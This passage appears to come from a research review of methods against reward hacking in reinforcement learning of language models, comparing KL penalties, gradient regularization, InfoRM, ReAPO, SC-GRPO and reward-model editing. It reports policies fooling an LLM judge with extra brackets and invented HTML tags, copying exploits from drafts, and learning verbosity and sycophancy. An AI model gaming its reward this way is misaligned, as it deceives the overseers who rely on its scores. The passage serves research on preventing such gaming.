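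| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with the judge and no KL penalty, the larger model learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and almost all its answers were wrong. The penalty prevented most of this collapse. With the rule-based reward, there was little collapse to prevent, and the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points. This fits iGRPO's KL ablation, which used exact answer matching and showed no benefit from the penalty.

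A KL penalty is probably weaker when a draft is in the prompt. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compute it on the augmented prompt, so the reference model is also conditioned on the draft. If the reference model copies an exploit from the prompt half the time and training raises this to 90%, the divergence is 0.37, counting only whether an answer is a copy. If the policy instead went from writing the exploit 1% of the time to 90% on the bare question, the divergence would be 3.8. The penalty would therefore be about a tenth as large for an exploit that the model can copy. Computing the penalty without the draft would fix this, but it would also penalise legitimate refinements that reuse the draft's work.

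Gradient regularization lets the policy move far from where it started, but steers it away from places where a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply. It maximises

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength. The idea is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks. A judge that falls for one odd arrangement of brackets may reject a nearly identical answer, and in the runs without a penalty the gradient grew as the hacking began. To apply the method, the optimiser computes the gradient, nudges the weights slightly along it, and computes it again on the same answers. In one set of maths runs this raised the time for the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

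The judge results in the table are strong, although the 1.5-billion-parameter figures appear to come from single runs. Regularization still didn't make up for the poor judge, because the larger model did better with the rule-based reward and no penalty. The rule-based reward added points for format to points for correctness, and regularization also kept the smaller model from concentrating on format when training with this reward. That could matter for iGRPO if its 7-billion-parameter runs did use both kinds of points.

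The supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits language well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour an exploit on a flat peak. They know of no reward with such an exploit, but the padding in the access-control task may be an example, since adding one more unnecessary feature never lowers that proxy's score.

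Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, got much worse results from gradient regularization. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt and measured true reward on prompts without the loophole. With plain reinforcement learning, true reward peaked at 0.51, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With gradient regularization, it was 0.39 after one pass and also zero after two. A loophole that the model can read in the prompt may be one of the flat exploits, though they didn't test this explanation.

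Their own method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, restricts where the weights can move:

1. Train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the change in each weight matrix.
3. During reinforcement learning, keep only the part of each gradient that lies along those directions, with more weight on the stronger ones.

True reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53 with one, five or ten directions. Using fewer directions suppressed the exploit for longer but reduced how much the model could learn. The method needs clean examples, and the evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model and one kind of loophole. The paper reports no run with randomly chosen directions, so slower learning in general could explain part of the benefit.

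This experiment is the closest of these to the copying problem in iGRPO because its loophole is in the prompt. But the loophole was a fixed part of the data, while the drafts in iGRPO change with the policy. None of the methods in this subsection has a published test with drafts that change in this way.

Another approach builds the restraint into the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer into a short list of numbers. Training favours numbers that predict which answer people prefer and penalises any other information they carry about the text, which is meant to discard irrelevant features such as length. In the compressed space, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. An optional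 penalty, IBL, therefore lowers an answer's reward in proportion to its distance from those earlier answers.

With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM won 55% of comparisons on general instructions against one trained with a standard reward model, and lost 16%. Against a policy trained with a standard reward model and a KL penalty, it won 45% and lost 20%. On prompts that test harmlessness, however, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with InfoRM alone than with the standard model and a KL penalty (30% wins, 38% losses). It did better than that baseline once IBL was added (34% wins, 27% losses).

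Miao and colleagues also propose using the share of outlying answers to decide when to stop training early, which requires no true labels during the run. If the original model already used an exploit often, though, answers containing it might not be outliers, so both the penalty and this check might miss it. A developer could easily extend iGRPO by also subtracting the IBL penalty from draft scores, but the same limitation would apply.

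### Changing what the draft does

In iGRPO, the model can often earn reward by copying the selected draft, because that draft has often already passed. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by showing the model only drafts that failed. The model first answers the question alone, and the process ends if the verifier accepts the answer. Otherwise the failed answer stays in the context and is marked as wrong in the prompt, and the model tries again, usually just once. If the verifier is consistent, repeating the failed answer earns no reward. During training, the share of retries that repeated the failed answer quickly fell to near zero.

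Each attempt gets its own advantage. Suppose one of four first attempts passes and one of the three retries passes. The seven rewards have a mean of 0.286, so each success gets +1.58 and each failure gets −0.63. A failed first attempt gets −0.63 even if its retry succeeds, so the model gains nothing by failing first. Unlike iGRPO, ReAPO also trains on answers to the bare question.

Averaged over seven maths and science benchmarks, ReAPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 21.1% with GRPO to 22.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 28.8% to 31.0% on Qwen3-4B. Its retries use extra tokens, but on a smaller model it needed 39% fewer tokens to reach the best accuracy that GRPO achieved with twice the group size. A variant that retried after every first attempt, right or wrong, used more tokens than ReAPO and scored lower.

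In ReAPO, the verifier still both selects the drafts that enter the prompt and scores the retries. If the verifier wrongly accepts an answer, training reinforces it as GRPO would, but the answer never enters the prompt, so no retry can copy it. If the verifier wrongly rejects an answer, the error does more harm than in GRPO, because the prompt tells the model to abandon a correct solution and a consistent verifier penalizes the model for repeating it.

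Retries could also help the model find new exploits, as happened in the checklist experiments when gpt-4o-mini could reflect on its failures and try again. Dao and colleagues planted no flaws in their verifier, so their results show that ReAPO discourages repeating failed answers, but not that it prevents reward hacking.

SC-GRPO keeps successful drafts but never lets the model see them while it writes. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, sample every answer from the bare question. If at least two of the eight answers pass and at least one fails, the algorithm takes each answer in turn and pairs it with another answer that passed. It then computes the model's prediction at every token twice, with and without that verified solution in the prompt. If D is the KL divergence between the two predictions, the token's update gets the weight

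D / (D + c)

where c is usually the 75th percentile of D in the batch. A token with D = c gets half the usual GRPO update, and a token whose prediction doesn't change gets none. The reward still decides whether each token becomes more or less likely.

The model can't earn reward by copying here, because it has nothing to copy when it writes. On Qwen3-8B, the average score over five benchmarks in maths, code and multi-step tasks was 47.4, against 39.4 for GRPO. Whole training steps took 2% longer on maths and 13% longer on code. The code benchmark used different unit tests for training and evaluation, which is some evidence that the gain there wasn't just overfitting to the training tests.

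Scores depended heavily on how the algorithm used the verified solution. On the code benchmark, SC-GRPO scored 43.2 and GRPO scored 39.6. Adding a loss that trained the model to match the predictions it makes after seeing the solution gave scores between 34.4 and 39.1. Also applying SC-GRPO's weights to groups with only one accepted answer lowered its score to 38.6 and made entropy collapse. So a single accepted answer was a poor guide even with a fairly reliable verifier.

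SC-GRPO also reuses the reward, since the verifier both picks the reference solution and determines the advantages. If the reference were an exploit, tokens carrying the same exploit in another accepted answer would probably get high weights, because seeing the reference makes them easier to predict, and training would then concentrate credit on the exploit. The method removes the incentive to copy, but it may not make exploits any less likely to spread, and Shan and colleagues didn't test it with a flawed verifier.

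### Repairing the reward

If a developer knows what the reward wrongly favours, correcting it helps selection and training at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do this for reward models that compute their score as w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers describing the answer and w is a list of weights. They consider seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each one they find the direction C in which h changes as the feature increases, and then reduce the score's dependence on it:

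new w = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

With λ = 1, the score no longer changes along C. The method sets λ separately for each feature and limits how much accuracy the reward model may lose on ordinary preference data. For a new dataset, it selects the features that most affect the scores, without needing to know which answers people prefer. The rest of the reward model stays the same.

Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. The 18.0-point gain came on a test containing only pairs in which people preferred the shorter or plainer answer. Accuracy there rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the same as guessing, so the edits removed much of a harmful preference but did not make the reward models good at judging those pairs.

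Liu and colleagues used one edited reward model both for best-of-N, with up to 256 answers, and for GRPO. In best-of-N it reduced unnecessary verbosity while quality stayed about the same. The GRPO results, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, were:

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
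| Llama-3.2-3B, original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

These results show no sign of reduced quality. However, selection and training were separate experiments, so they don't show what happens when the selected answer enters a training prompt. The method also can't correct a rule-based verifier or a prompted judge, because neither has a weight vector to edit. It covers only features listed in advance.

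An experiment could run iGRPO three ways, using the edited reward model only to select drafts, only to score refinements, and for both. Comparing the results would show how much of the verbosity came from each use.
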